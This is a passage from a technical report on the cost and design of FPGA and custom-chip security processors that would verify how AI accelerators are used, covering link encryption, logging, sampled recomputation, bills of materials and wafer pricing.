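If the accelerator encrypts its own traffic, a security processor on the link receives only encrypted data. It can still measure the traffic or cut it off, but to inspect the contents it needs the keys and has to decrypt and re-encrypt everything, which doubles the number of AES-GCM circuits. Cankaya says this is mainly an Nvidia problem for now, since Google's, Amazon's and AMD's accelerators don't encrypt the links between chips.

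Petrie and Aarne also describe a scheme that takes less computation, for devices that can't encrypt everything. Two guarantee processors share a secret random selection of data blocks. The selected blocks carry real tags, some of which the recipient checks, and the rest carry fake tags that look the same. An attacker who alters many blocks will eventually alter one with a real tag. Tagging one block in 100 cuts the work by a factor of about 100, although the encryption hardware should keep running between real tags so that its activity doesn't reveal them. Anyone on the link can still read the data with this scheme.

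### Memory for holding data

A device that only forwards data needs very little memory, but one that inspects data before releasing it has to store whatever arrives in the meantime. Holding traffic in both directions for 10 microseconds takes 2 megabytes on an 800-gigabit link and 30 megabytes on Rubin's NVLink (own estimates, calculated as speed × time). Either amount can fit on the chip itself.

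Some rules need far more memory. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a record of every accelerator that contributed to its data, in order to count the computation behind a model. The record takes up about 30 megabytes for a million accelerators. They also suggest delaying data from outside the cluster by a few seconds, so that an operator can't secretly split one large job between clusters it claims are independent. Holding three seconds of traffic at 800 gigabits per second takes 300 gigabytes, slightly more than the memory in a Rubin accelerator (own estimate).

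Delaying traffic with the outside world would be a poor use of a per-accelerator device. Cankaya estimates that 256 accelerators answering users' requests exchange a total of less than one gigabit per second with the outside world. A shared device at the edge of the data centre could delay all of that traffic for three seconds with less than 0.4 gigabytes of memory (own estimate).

### Signatures and rule-checking software

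The security processor uses public-key cryptography to sign its reports, check that updates are genuine and exchange encryption keys. Each of these operations takes much more computation than encrypting a block with AES, but they are rare, so a small dedicated circuit is enough. This holds even with the newer algorithms that Petrie and Aarne recommend, which are designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

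Starting a very large job is the exception, because in this scheme each guarantee processor encrypts its key separately for every accelerator that will receive its data. If 100,000 accelerators all need to communicate with one another, each processor performs about 100,000 encryptions. At an assumed 1,000 per second, this would delay the job's start by 100 seconds (own estimate). A central service that approves connections could reduce the work.

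The rules run as software on a small general-purpose processor. Nvidia's accelerators reportedly already contain 10 to 40 such processors for internal management, so adding a few to a security processor should not make it much bigger. The amount of storage needed for the logs is less certain. Petrie and Aarne assume that an accelerator runs about ten kernels (small programs, such as one matrix multiplication) per second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. Three months of logs would then take up 78 gigabytes. Ten per second looks low, however, because many kernels finish in well under a millisecond. At 1,000 per second, three months of logs would take up 7.8 terabytes unless the device compressed repeated entries (own estimates).

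Petrie and Aarne also consider having a language model read the logs for signs of disguised work. Running the model on the security processor would require much more arithmetic and memory than applying fixed rules. They suggest it could run on the monitored accelerator or on separate secure hardware.

### Recomputing part of the accelerator's work

Logs and traffic records show what an operator claims the accelerator did, which may differ from what it actually did. The most demanding function on Petrie and Aarne's list checks the claim by repeating a random sample of the calculations and comparing the results. They would like the guarantee processor to keep up with one streaming multiprocessor (SM), the basic computing unit of an Nvidia accelerator, which they put at 1/192 of a Blackwell chip.

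The number of SMs is uncertain. Chu and colleagues give 160 for Blackwell and 224 for Rubin, but I could not find Nvidia's own figure for the B200. If it has 160, each SM performs about 31 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 26 trillion if it has 192, so the requirement would be a fifth larger than Petrie and Aarne thought. Each of Rubin's SMs is much faster, at 78 trillion operations per second, which is 4% of the speed of an entire H100 (own estimates: 8-bit speed ÷ number of SMs). If Rubin's 336 billion transistors and maximum power were divided equally among its SMs, each would get 1.5 billion transistors and about 10 watts.

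A security processor that checks workloads by recomputing results is a small accelerator, not just a traffic filter. A filter's size depends on the speed of the link, and it doesn't need to interpret the data. A device that recomputes results needs matrix arithmetic in every number format the accelerator supports. It also has to allow for small rounding differences, which can occur when the same numbers are added in a different order. Each new accelerator generation requires a faster device, because one designed to match a Blackwell SM would do only 40% of the work of a Rubin SM.

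It also needs the accelerator's data, which Petrie and Aarne would have it read directly from the accelerator's memory over PCIe. One SM's share of Rubin's memory bandwidth is 86 gigabytes per second (own estimate: 19.2 terabytes per second ÷ 224), two-thirds of what a 16-lane PCIe 6.0 link can carry in one direction. Reading at that rate could slow the accelerator's ordinary traffic. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a sophisticated operator might feed the device false data, in which case the recomputed results would prove nothing.

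The requirement can shrink a great deal, though. Petrie and Aarne say that less than one SM "could be workable", and a simple calculation supports them. If the device checks a random fraction *s* of all calculations and the operator falsifies *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is:

> chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

A device that checks 1/224 of a Rubin's work has a 99% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1,000 calculations. A device 100 times weaker has the same chance after 100,000 falsified calculations. At Petrie and Aarne's rate of ten kernels per second, an accelerator doing only falsified work would run that many in under three hours (own estimates). These estimates assume that the operator can't predict which calculations the device will check and that a false result is clearly different from a rounding error. A delay of hours could be acceptable in an agreement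 concerned with months-long training runs, and the weaker device would need less than one trillion operations per second.

Cankaya would leave recomputation out of the device. The tap on the link would only record times and hashes and sign them, and a separate group of computers would later repeat selected calculations from data the operator had kept. Many accelerators could share those computers, so each security processor could remain a traffic filter. But the operator would have to store more data, and the verifier would learn of a violation too late to block the job.

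## The unit cost of an FPGA version

An FPGA version needs no new silicon, so its parts have prices today. The FPGA makes up 71% to 86% of the cost in the bill of materials below, and its price to a large buyer is the least certain figure.

### What an FPGA buyer pays for

The configurable part of an FPGA is a grid of lookup tables, tiny memories that store the output for every combination of a few inputs. A designer can connect thousands of them to make a circuit that reads packet headers or computes hashes. The buyer also pays for larger blocks of memory, transceivers (the SerDes lanes that connect the chip to fast links), and fixed-function blocks, which are circuits for common jobs such as PCIe, Ethernet and AES-GCM encryption. Fixed-function blocks take much less silicon and power than the same circuits made from lookup tables, but they can't be changed later.

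The simpler checks need little logic. In Cankaya's design for a network tap, twelve SHA-3 hash circuits take about 66,000 lookup tables, or 13% of the 522,720 in the Kintex UltraScale+ KU15P, a mid-range FPGA from AMD. Reading headers at 400 gigabits per second takes another 5% to 10%, so the two jobs together use less than a quarter of the chip. Cankaya prices the whole chip at about $4,000 in volume.

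The $4,000 price is plausible. *XCKU15P-2FFVA1156E*, a price comparison from December 2025, lists single chips at $5,252 to $6,807 from four large US distributors, so $4,000 would be a 24% discount on the lowest price. The industrial-temperature version costs more, mostly $8,400 to $9,500 according to *XCKU15P-2FFVE1517I*. One reseller offered it for $1,029, but anyone building a security device would first have to rule out counterfeit or recycled chips.

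The KU15P's transceivers are a bigger problem than its price. The fastest run at about 33 gigabits per second, while a modern 400-gigabit link usually has four lanes running at 100 gigabits per second each. The chip has plenty of logic for the hashing, but it needs converter chips to spread each fast lane over several slower ones. Its successor won't help much. CNX Software's *AMD Kintex UltraScale+ Gen 2 mid-range FPGA family to be available* (2026) reports fewer lookup tables, only slightly faster connections, and no chips before the end of 2026.

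Hashing a copy of the traffic is also less demanding than encrypting and gating it in-line. A tap that falls behind loses some evidence but doesn't hold up the accelerator, as an in-line device would. Taps of this lighter kind are already in use. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange, which has disclosed that it uses dozens of FPGA devices to record trading traffic.

### Chips with fast enough lanes

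AMD's Versal Premium series has transceivers that run at up to 112 gigabits per second. The table's specifications come from AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2026). The 2VP3202 belongs to the series' second generation, whose samples were due to reach customers in 2026, according to *AMD Targets High-Bandwidth, High-Performance Workloads with Its Versal Premium Gen. 2 FPGA*.

| Chip | Logic cells | Lanes at 100 Gb/s or more | 400 Gb/s Ethernet ports | Built-in encryption | Largest PCIe links | List price for one |
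|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|
| VP1102 | 1.6 million | 32 | 7 | 1,200 Gb/s | Two PCIe 5.0 x4 | €15,560 |
| VP1202 | 2.0 million | 10 | 1 | 400 Gb/s | Two PCIe 5.0 x8 | €15,143 |
| VP1502 | 3.8 million | 30 | 3 | 800 Gb/s | Two PCIe 5.0 x8 | $36,885 |
| VP1802 | 7.4 million | 70 | 7 | 1,600 Gb/s | Two PCIe 5.0 x8 | €65,393 |
| 2VP3202 | 1.7 million | 12 | 2 | 800 Gb/s | Two PCIe 6.0 x8 | None found |

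The prices come from product pages at two distributors: DigiKey's *XCVP1102-1MSIVSVA2785*, DigiKey's *XCVP1202-2MSEVSVA2785*, Avnet's *XCVP1502-2MSEVSVA2785* and, for the VP1802, another DigiKey page.

The VP1102 and VP1202 cost almost the same. The VP1202 has more logic, but the VP1102 has three times as many fast lanes and seven times as many 400-gigabit Ethernet ports. The VP1502 costs more than twice as much as the VP1102 and has fewer of these lanes and ports. A designer who chose by logic size could easily pay more for a chip with too few fast lanes or Ethernet ports for the job.

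Altera and Achronix sell possible alternatives. Intel's *FPGA Transceivers* lists a transceiver speed of 116 gigabits per second for the Agilex 7 family, which now belongs to Altera, formerly wholly owned by Intel. Achronix's Speedster AC7t800 is a mid-range chip with 400-gigabit Ethernet and PCIe 5.0, for smart network cards and similar products. Searches found no public price for either, so the estimates here use AMD's chips.

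None of these chips has a single power rating, because an FPGA's consumption depends on its configuration. The bill of materials below assumes about 100 watts.

### The host link

No chip in the table can sit in-line on a 16-lane PCIe link using only its fixed blocks. The 2VP3202 comes closest. One of its two eight-lane PCIe 6.0 links could connect to the accelerator and the other to the host, carrying 64 gigabytes per second each way. That is half the speed of the reference case but the same as a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 link.

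Reaching full speed would take two 16-lane controllers built from lookup tables, which would use up logic and add engineering work. If the accelerator could split its link in two, a pair of FPGAs could each handle half, but most of the parts cost would double. An Agilex 7 or Speedster would also need two 16-lane controllers on one chip to reach full speed.

Encryption is less of an obstacle. At half width, the traffic in both directions totals 1,024 gigabits per second, slightly more than the 2VP3202's two general encryption engines can process. But AMD lists IDE, the PCIe standard's built-in encryption, among the features of the chip's PCIe block, so the device could encrypt the link there instead.

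### The network link

The VP1102 is the best match for an 800-gigabit network port, but Nvidia's ConnectX-9 card uses lanes of 200 gigabits per second, which are too fast for the FPGA. Each side of the device therefore needs a converter chip. The FPGA's Ethernet blocks also support at most 400 gigabits per second, so the device would have to treat the link as two 400-gigabit connections or include an 800-gigabit block made from lookup tables.

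With two connections on each side, the device needs 16 lanes and four Ethernet ports, and the VP1102 has 32 lanes and seven ports. DigiKey's price is for the slowest speed grade, so a buyer would need to check that the lanes reach full speed in that grade. Encrypting everything in both directions requires a throughput of 1,600 gigabits per second, 400 more than the chip's fixed engines provide. About eight AES-GCM circuits made from lookup tables could supply the rest (own estimate, assuming each circuit processes 16 bytes per cycle at 391 million cycles per second, the clock speed of an FPGA network card described below).

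The VP1102 should have enough logic. Four times Cankaya's figures for reading headers and hashing is 51% to 66% of the chip's lookup tables (own estimate), which leaves at least a third for encryption and rules.

Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card. The VP1102's PCIe connections are too narrow for that, but the 2VP3202 could do it. Its two PCIe connections together carry 128 gigabytes per second each way, more than the 100 that an 800-gigabit port requires, and it has exactly the two Ethernet ports it would need. It would still need a converter on the network side and more encryption circuits.

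### The scale-up links

No single FPGA in AMD's range can handle the scale-up traffic of a Blackwell or Rubin accelerator. An in-line device on Rubin needs 144 lanes at 200 gigabits per second, or 288 at 100 after conversion. The VP1802 has 70, so the device would need five, at a total list price of about €327,000 for a $55,000 accelerator. A device on Blackwell would need three. Even on the H100, which has slower lanes, the device needs 72 lanes, two more than the VP1802 has.

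Encryption further raises the number of FPGAs needed. With its lanes at full speed, Rubin carries 28,800 gigabits per second in both directions combined. Encrypting that would take 72 of AMD's fixed encryption engines, or 18 VP1802s unless lookup tables handled some of the encryption. At the lower speed Nvidia now lists, 24,000 gigabits per second, it would take 60 engines, or 15 VP1802s (own estimates). There may also be no standard converter that can communicate with Nvidia's custom lanes. Altera describes a 224-gigabit transceiver for future FPGAs, which would remove the need to split each lane in two, but an in-line device would still need 144 of these transceivers.

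A more realistic design would send the FPGA only part of the traffic. *FENIX* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network switch built this way, with a switch chip and an FPGA on the same board. The paper reports that switches carry several terabits per second while commercial FPGAs sustain only hundreds of gigabits, so the switch chip processes everything and sends the FPGA a limited stream of selected features to analyze. Cankaya suggests a similar design for AI racks, in which the scale-up switch chip copies a sample of its traffic to a monitoring port. The copying would add little silicon and no delay, but only the switch's manufacturer could build it in, and the result would be a passive tap.

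### A working 200-gigabit prototype

The closest thing to a working security processor may be the open-source network card described in *SCENIC* (Ramhorst, Heer and colleagues, 2026). It is built on AMD's Alveo V80, a ready-made card with a Versal chip. Traffic enters through a fixed Ethernet block and a filter, then passes through a circuit that handles RDMA, a method for moving data between computers' memories without involving their CPUs. Up to 16 custom circuits can process the data on its way to or from a CPU, GPU or solid-state drive.

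One of the demonstrations is a firewall that works much like a security processor. A custom circuit sorts the traffic by source at full speed, small Arm processors on the same chip read the totals and choose a policy, and a rate limiter enforces it. The processors take about 0.3 microseconds to read a value from the circuit, which is too slow to examine every packet but fast enough to adjust the rules.

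In RDMA tests, SCENIC used all the available network bandwidth and performed about as well as commercial 200-gigabit cards, with slightly longer delays. Transfers to AMD GPUs also reached the link's limit. Transfers to Nvidia GPUs were slower, especially reads, which Ramhorst and colleagues attribute partly to the test server's PCIe settings. Earlier projects had also found GPU-to-FPGA transfers slow, so a security processor that reads an accelerator's memory to recompute its work might have the same problem.

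The basic design uses 11.5% of the V80's lookup tables and 17.1% of one type of on-chip memory. If the V80's chip matches the largest in AMD's Versal HBM series, the design uses about 296,000 lookup tables, equal to 41% of those on a VP1102 (own estimate). A device that only inspects and forwards packets could leave out the RDMA and memory-access circuits. But the measured design doesn't encrypt the traffic, and it runs at a quarter of the speed of an 800-gigabit port.

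Quadrupling the speed from 200 to 800 gigabits per second is difficult because FPGAs have slow clocks. SCENIC's clock runs at 391 million cycles per second, so the design must move about 512 bits per cycle to reach 200 gigabits per second and would have to move about 2,048 to reach 800 (own estimate). A packet of about 4,200 bytes takes 167 nanoseconds to arrive at 200 gigabits per second, which gives the circuits 65 cycles before the next one. At 800 gigabits per second, they would have about 16. Searches found no published in-line FPGA design that encrypts and gates traffic at 800 gigabits per second, the speed that the network-link estimate assumes.

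### From list price to volume price

Avnet lists the VP1502 at $36,885 for one and $32,334 each for 16 or more, a 12% discount. A customer ordering tens of thousands would negotiate directly with AMD, and those prices are secret.

AMD's evaluation boards suggest that the discounts can be much larger. AMD sells a complete board with a VP1802 for $17,995, while DigiKey lists the chip alone at €65,393. At one dollar per euro, which probably understates the chip's price, the board costs 28% as much as the chip. The gap is smaller for the VP1202, whose board AMD sells for $11,994, or 79% of the chip's list price. AMD may sell these boards at a loss to win customers, so they are weak evidence of what it would charge for a large order.

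Supply could keep prices high. DigiKey's *XCKU15P-2FFVE1517I* showed a lead time of 16 weeks for the industrial KU15P in October 2025, and by May 2026 DigiKey was quoting 40 weeks. DigiKey has stopped taking back orders for the VP1102. Avnet has 162 VP1502s in stock and gives a factory lead time of 280 weeks, though that figure may be a placeholder. Cankaya guesses that manufacturers make a few million mid-range and high-end FPGAs a year. An agreement that put one or two on every new accelerator could need a large share of them.

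The estimate below assumes that the VP1102 costs between 28% and 76% of its list price. The low percentage comes from the VP1802 board, and the high one comes from Cankaya's volume price for the KU15P. This gives a range of about $4,000 to $12,000, with $8,000 as the middle (own estimate). The host-link version uses the same figures because the 2VP3202 has a similar amount of logic, although the 2VP3202 could cost more at first because it is new.

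### The bill of materials

All the amounts in the table are this report's own estimates for one device. The amounts for everything except the FPGA and the optics are allowances rather than supplier quotes.

| Item | Host link, middle | Network link, low | Network link, middle | Network link, high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FPGA | $8,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |
| Memory | $250 | $100 | $250 | $500 |
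| Clock parts | $60 | $30 | $60 | $100 |
| Power regulators | $200 | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Lane converters | – | $200 | $400 | $800 |
| Connectors, cables and optics | $100 | $150 | $400 | $1,800 |
| Secure element | $5 | $0 | $5 | $10 |
| Circuit board | $300 | $150 | $300 | $500 |
| Assembly and test | $400 | $200 | $400 | $800 |
| **Total** | **$9,315** | **$4,930** | **$10,015** | **$16,810** |

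The middle memory figure covers 16 gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte, plus a small flash chip to store the FPGA's configuration. AMD has since announced Versal chips with memory inside the package (Killian, 2026, *New AMD Versal SoCs Deliver Big Bandwidth Wins Via On-Package LPDDR5X*). Such a chip would move most of this cost into the FPGA's price and leave fewer exposed wires for an attacker to probe.

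The middle case assumes that a short copper cable connects the device to the network card, and that the operator moves the card's existing optical transceiver to the device. If that short link needs its own optics, it takes the equivalent of four 400-gigabit transceivers, which cost $1,800 at Cankaya's price of $450 each.

The secure element is a small chip that stores keys and proves the device's identity. It adds almost nothing to the unit cost, but it may be unnecessary. *A firmware TPM inside an AMD Spartan UltraScale+ FPGA* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes software that runs inside an FPGA and does the work of a TPM, a common type of secure element.

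AMD's VP1202 board, priced at $11,994, provides a rough check on the host-link total of $9,315. The board's price covers a similar chip, the supporting parts, assembly and AMD's margin. The host-link total is 22% lower and includes no margin for the device's supplier.

A $10,000 device would add 6.7% to the all-in cost of a Rubin accelerator, more than the 5% that Petrie and Aarne would accept if regulations required it. Rubin has two such network ports, so covering both would add about $20,000, or 13%. Even in the low case, two devices would add 6.6%. The cost of one FPGA device per port therefore fits only under the 20% limit for projects with high-level political support. These figures don't include the supplier's margin, electricity or engineering.

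For a passive tap on a 400-gigabit link, replacing the VP1102 with a $4,000 KU15P lowers the middle total to about $6,000 (own estimate).

### What the extra money buys

The main benefit of an FPGA is that its circuits can be changed. SCENIC replaces the module that controls network congestion in about eight milliseconds, and can hide that delay by preparing the new module while the old one is running. The owner of a security processor could fix a flawed encryption circuit in the same way, unless the flaw was in a fixed block.

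An FPGA also makes it harder to tamper with the design during manufacturing. Achronix's *Defense and Hardware Assurance* argues that most of the supply chain never handles the critical circuits, because the customer loads them at the end. Achronix sells FPGAs, but the argument is sound, though limited. A saboteur at the factory would have to attack a general-purpose chip without knowing where the important circuits will be.

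Publishing the configuration gives auditors less assurance on a fast FPGA than on a slow one. They can check the lookup tables against the published design, but the Versal chips also rely on AMD's own fixed circuits for PCIe, Ethernet, encryption and start-up. An FPGA needs fixed circuits to be fast enough for these links, and a rival state can't inspect them by reading the configuration.

Cankaya proposes a way around this for passive taps. The operator puts an optical splitter on the tap's output, sees every bit that goes to the verifier, and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the output contains nothing else. Then only the verifier has to trust the chip, and a public configuration matters less. The method works less well for an in-line device, because the operator would also need to know that the device won't block legitimate traffic or misuse its keys.

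In November 2026, AMD announced Versal chips with built-in tamper protection. A second chip with sensors covers the whole back of the main chip and stops it from starting if someone disturbs or removes the cover (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*). The protected chips belong to the AI Edge Gen 2 range, which has at most 24 transceivers, PCIe links of no more than four lanes and no high-speed encryption engines, so they are too slow to carry the traffic in any of the three cases. A protected chip could hold the keys and rules beside a faster, unprotected FPGA, but an attacker could then target the wires between them, and the extra chip would add to the unit cost.

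A reconfigurable chip also gives attackers another target. An FPGA loads its configuration file from memory each time it starts, so anyone who can replace the file can remove the checks without touching the silicon. Manufacturers encrypt the file and check its signature to prevent this, but in 2020 researchers broke the configuration encryption of AMD's older 7-series chips (then sold under the Xilinx name). No update could repair the flaw because it was in the silicon.

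Newer chips such as AMD's Versal have stronger defences, but Versal's start-up hardware checks the configuration with RSA or ECDSA signatures, which a large quantum computer could forge. *Post-Quantum Signed and Encrypted Boot on AMD Versal with wolfBoot* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) describes start-up software that adds a quantum-resistant signature check on a Versal board. The built-in hardware still has to load that software, so the first step probably depends on RSA or ECDSA.

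Keys can also leak while the device is running. *Side-Channel Leakage Assessment of an FPGA-Based AES-256 Implementation Using TVLA* (Waszkiewicz, 2026) measured the power use and radio emissions of an AES circuit on a 7-series FPGA. After 20,000 measurements in each setup, 84 points in the power signal and 10 in the emissions depended detectably on the data. The test did not try to recover the key. A custom chip could leak in the same way, but an FPGA's designer can load a better-protected circuit after finding the problem.

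The hardest question about updates may be who approves them. Whoever can sign a new configuration can also sign one that removes the checks, so rival governments would each want a veto. Vetoes would slow urgent repairs, and being able to make those repairs is a large part of the reason for paying more for an FPGA.

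## The unit cost of a custom chip

A custom chip (ASIC) for the host or network link would cost about $35 in volume, compared with about $8,000 for the FPGA it would replace. A chip for the scale-up links would cost about $330. These two ASIC prices exclude the engineering cost, which the ASIC's owner pays separately but an FPGA's price already includes. Both are this report's estimates, as are all amounts below without a named source.

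### From wafer to working chip

A chip factory, or foundry, prints many copies of a chip on a round silicon wafer, usually 300 millimetres across, and cuts it into dies, the bare chips. The number of dies depends on the wafer's diameter *d* and the area *A* of each die:

> dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 100 mm² die, that gives 707 − 67 = 640 dies.

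Some of them won't work, because a speck of dust or a flaw in the silicon can ruin a circuit. If defects fall at random, with *D* of them per square centimetre, the share of good dies is:

> yield ≈ e^(−A × D)

At 0.1 defects per cm², the 100 mm² die has a yield of 90.5%, which leaves about 580 good dies.

Both formulas are simplifications. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 millimetres of a wafer are unusable, which would lower the 640 dies to about 614. Defects also tend to cluster, which ruins fewer dies than if they were scattered, because several can land on the same die. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End Co-Design of Neural Network Processors* (Du, Huang and Zardini, 2026) accounts for this with the formula (1 + AD/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the yield in the example rises only from 90.5% to 90.7%.

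The defect rate is harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 40% to 70%, most likely 60%, for the B200's two dies of roughly 800 mm² each, which implies 0.04 to 0.11 defects per cm². *CATCH* (Graening, Talukdar and colleagues, 2025), a cost model for chips built from several dies, assumes 0.5 per cm², of which about a third would fall harmlessly between circuits on a 5-nanometre chip. With the remaining defects, the simple formula gives a yield of only 7% for Nvidia's dies. But accelerator makers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die, so Epoch AI's yields may include some dies with defects. The estimates below use 0.1 per cm², or 0.3 in the high case.

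### What a wafer costs

Foundries name each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, after a nominal size in nanometres. Smaller nodes are newer and have denser circuits and more expensive wafers. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes most advanced chips, doesn't publish its prices, and large customers pay less than small ones.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured launch prices per wafer of $3,000 for 28 nm, $6,000 for 10 nm, $10,000 for 7 nm and $16,000 for 5 nm. Searches found no price from 2025 or 2026 for 16 or 12 nm. Graening and colleagues give $0.056 per square millimetre for 12 nm, or about $4,000 per wafer, based on 2020 prices. Du and colleagues use $5,000 for a 28 nm wafer, although 28 nm is an older process and should be cheaper than 12 nm. Given these figures, $5,000 per wafer is a reasonable guess for 12 nm.

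The evidence is better for newer nodes. Epoch AI puts a 5 nm wafer at $16,000 to $19,000 for 2024 and 2025, with a median of $17,500. TrendForce has since reported single-digit percentage increases for 3 to 7 nm in 2026, and Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reported a rise that seemed to be 5% to 10%, starting in the second half of the year. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports another 5% to 10% in 2027, plus a premium of 10% to 15% for customers who want more high-performance chips than they originally ordered. If these are three separate increases, together they add about 21%.

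Prices for older nodes will also rise. TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) reports that chip designers have already received notices, and TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that the increase may reach 20%.

| Node | Earlier price | Price used here (low / middle / high) | Cost of a good 100 mm² die |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
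| 12 nm | $4,000 | $4,000 / $5,000 / $6,000 | $9 |
| 7 nm | $10,000 | $10,000 / $12,000 / $14,000 | $21 |
| 5 nm | $17,500 | $17,500 / $21,000 / $25,000 | $36 |

The last column divides the middle price by 580 good dies. Even reported prices can differ widely. TrendForce cites one source that prices a 3 nm wafer at about $20,000 and another that prices it at $25,000 to $27,000. An error of that size in the 5 nm wafer price would change the die cost in the table by about $10.

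### Which node each link needs

The required lane speed largely determines which process node the chip needs. AMD's Kintex UltraScale+ FPGAs, made on a 16 nm process, have lanes that reach about 33 gigabits per second, just enough for PCIe 5.0, which needs 32. PCIe 6.0 needs 64, and AMD's 7 nm Versal Premium chips reach 112, so 7 nm is a safe choice for it. Nvidia's Blackwell has NVLink lanes that run at 200 gigabits per second, and Epoch AI places its process in TSMC's 5 nm family. These products show only that a speed is possible on a node, and a skilled designer may be able to go faster on the same node.

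The network link could use a chip made on either a 7 or a 5 nm process. Ports like those on Nvidia's newest network card run at 200 gigabits per second per lane, and a 7 nm chip would need converter chips to connect to them. These are listed at $400 in the FPGA bill of materials. A 5 nm chip costs only a few dollars more to make and needs no converters, so the unit cost is much lower at 5 nm, although the design cost is higher.

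### How large the chip is

A designer estimates a chip's area by adding up the areas of its blocks. We found no published areas for the main blocks at these nodes, so the table below uses assumed values.

A PCIe lane takes 0.5 mm², and a 200-gigabit-per-second lane takes 1 mm². Memory takes 0.4 mm² per megabyte on the two newer nodes and 1 mm² per megabyte on 12 nm. The chip has enough memory to hold about 10 microseconds of traffic. The root of trust, a block that stores keys and checks the firmware at start-up, could come from an open-source project such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. It shares an allowance with the small processors and the circuits that read headers and hash a sample of the traffic.

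Under Petrie and Aarne's method, encrypting NVLink traffic would take 2.7% of Blackwell's arithmetic, which gives a rough upper limit on the area of the encryption circuits. That share of Blackwell's 1,600 mm² of silicon is 43 mm², or 0.38 mm² for each of the 113 AES-GCM circuits. The real circuits should be much smaller, so the table assumes 0.1 mm² each on the newer nodes and 0.25 mm² on 12 nm.

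| Area in mm² | Host link, PCIe 5.0 (12 nm) | Host link, PCIe 6.0 (7 nm) | Network link, 800 Gb/s (5 nm) | Scale-up, Rubin (5 nm) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SerDes lanes | 16 | 16 | 8 | 144 |
| Link controllers | 10 | 5 | 4 | 36 |
| AES-GCM circuits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 19 |
| Memory | 4 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Root of trust, processors, checks | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wiring and spare area (25%) | 10 | 7 | 5 | 54 |
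| **Total, rounded** | **50** | **35** | **25** | **270** |

Lanes are the largest block in every column. Removing encryption from the scale-up chip would shrink it by less than a tenth.

Recomputing part of the accelerator's work would also take little silicon. If Blackwell has 160 streaming multiprocessors, each one's share of the dies is about 10 mm². Adding that area to the network chip would raise the cost of its die from $8 to about $11. The memory to feed such a unit would cost more than the unit, and someone would still have to design the unit.

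### When the lanes run out of edge

Fast data lanes usually sit along the edge of a chip, where the wires to the package are shortest. In Graening and colleagues' model, a die gets larger when its connections don't fit close enough to the edge, even if the extra silicon in the middle is unused.

The scale-up chip comes close to this limit. If each lane is 0.5 mm wide and 2 mm deep, 144 lanes need 72 mm of edge. A square die with that perimeter has sides of 18 mm and an area of 324 mm², a fifth more than the 270 mm² its circuits need. The designer could avoid nearly all of this waste with a die of about 25 by 11 mm, which has the same perimeter.

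Lanes 0.8 mm wide would be a bigger problem because they would need 115 mm of edge. Graening and colleagues give the largest area that a foundry can print in one exposure as 33 by 26 mm, which has a perimeter of 118 mm. A die that size would cost about $830 at the middle wafer price.

Four smaller chips could do the same job. Rubin's 36 NVLink connections are separate, so each chip could handle nine of them with 36 lanes, and the four would only have to share keys, rules and traffic counts. Each die would be about 70 mm² and have more than enough edge for the wider lanes. Four cost $97, compared with $124 for the single 270 mm² die, because a defect ruins less silicon.

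### Packaging, testing and keys

A die needs a package that connects it to the circuit board and carries away heat. A security processor can use an ordinary package. The B200 needs a more complex one to join two large dies to stacks of memory, which Epoch AI estimates costs $1,100. Searches found no current price for an ordinary package, so this report assumes $10 for each small chip and $80 for the scale-up chip, which has far more high-speed connections. As a rough comparison, Epoch AI prices the simpler type of advanced packaging at $12,000 per wafer, or $54 for a 270 mm² die.

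The factory tests each die before packaging, to avoid wasting a package on a bad one, and tests the finished chip again. In a common method, the tester loads a pattern of ones and zeros through a chain of the chip's storage cells, runs the circuits and reads out the result. Graening and colleagues calculate the cost as:

> test cost = tester's cost per second × patterns × length of the chain × clock period

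With invented but plausible values of $0.05 per second of testing, 10,000 patterns, a chain of 10,000 cells and a 20-nanosecond clock period, a test takes two seconds and costs $0.10. Checking fast lanes for errors takes longer, perhaps a minute, which would add $3.

If the scale-up die has a yield of 76% and the test finds 95% of the faulty dies, about 1.5% of the dies that pass are still faulty. For most chips, these missed faults are a modest expense. In a security processor, the encryption and blocking circuits also need to fail safely, so its maker may want to pay for more thorough tests.

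Each chip then needs its own secret key to sign reports. It is safer for the chip to generate this key internally and reveal only the matching public key for the factory to record, because anyone who copied secret keys at the factory could later impersonate the chips. The test chain can read almost everything on the chip, so the factory must permanently disable it before the chip generates its key. The allowance for testing and key setup is $6 for a small chip and $20 for the scale-up chip, mostly for equipment time and secure handling.

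### The price of the finished chip

The last input is the supplier's margin. The wafer price already includes the foundry's profit, and TSMC (2026) reports an operating margin of 50.8% for 2025. The company that sells the chip adds its own:

> chip price = (die + package + test and keys) ÷ share that survive packaging ÷ (1 − supplier's margin)

The middle case assumes that 97% of chips survive and that the supplier keeps 30% of the price. This margin is low for a chip company because it doesn't have to cover design, as such margins usually do. The estimate counts design separately.

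The low case halves the area and the allowances for packaging and testing, and uses the low wafer price, 98% survival and a 20% margin. The high case doubles the area, triples the allowances, and uses the high wafer price, the higher defect rate, 95% survival and a 50% margin.

| Case | Good dies per wafer | Die | Package | Test and keys | Chip price, middle | Range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
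| Host link, PCIe 5.0 (12 nm) | 1,255 | $4 | $10 | $6 | $29 | $12–$130 |
| Host link, PCIe 6.0 (7 nm) | 1,841 | $7 | $10 | $6 | $33 | $14–$140 |
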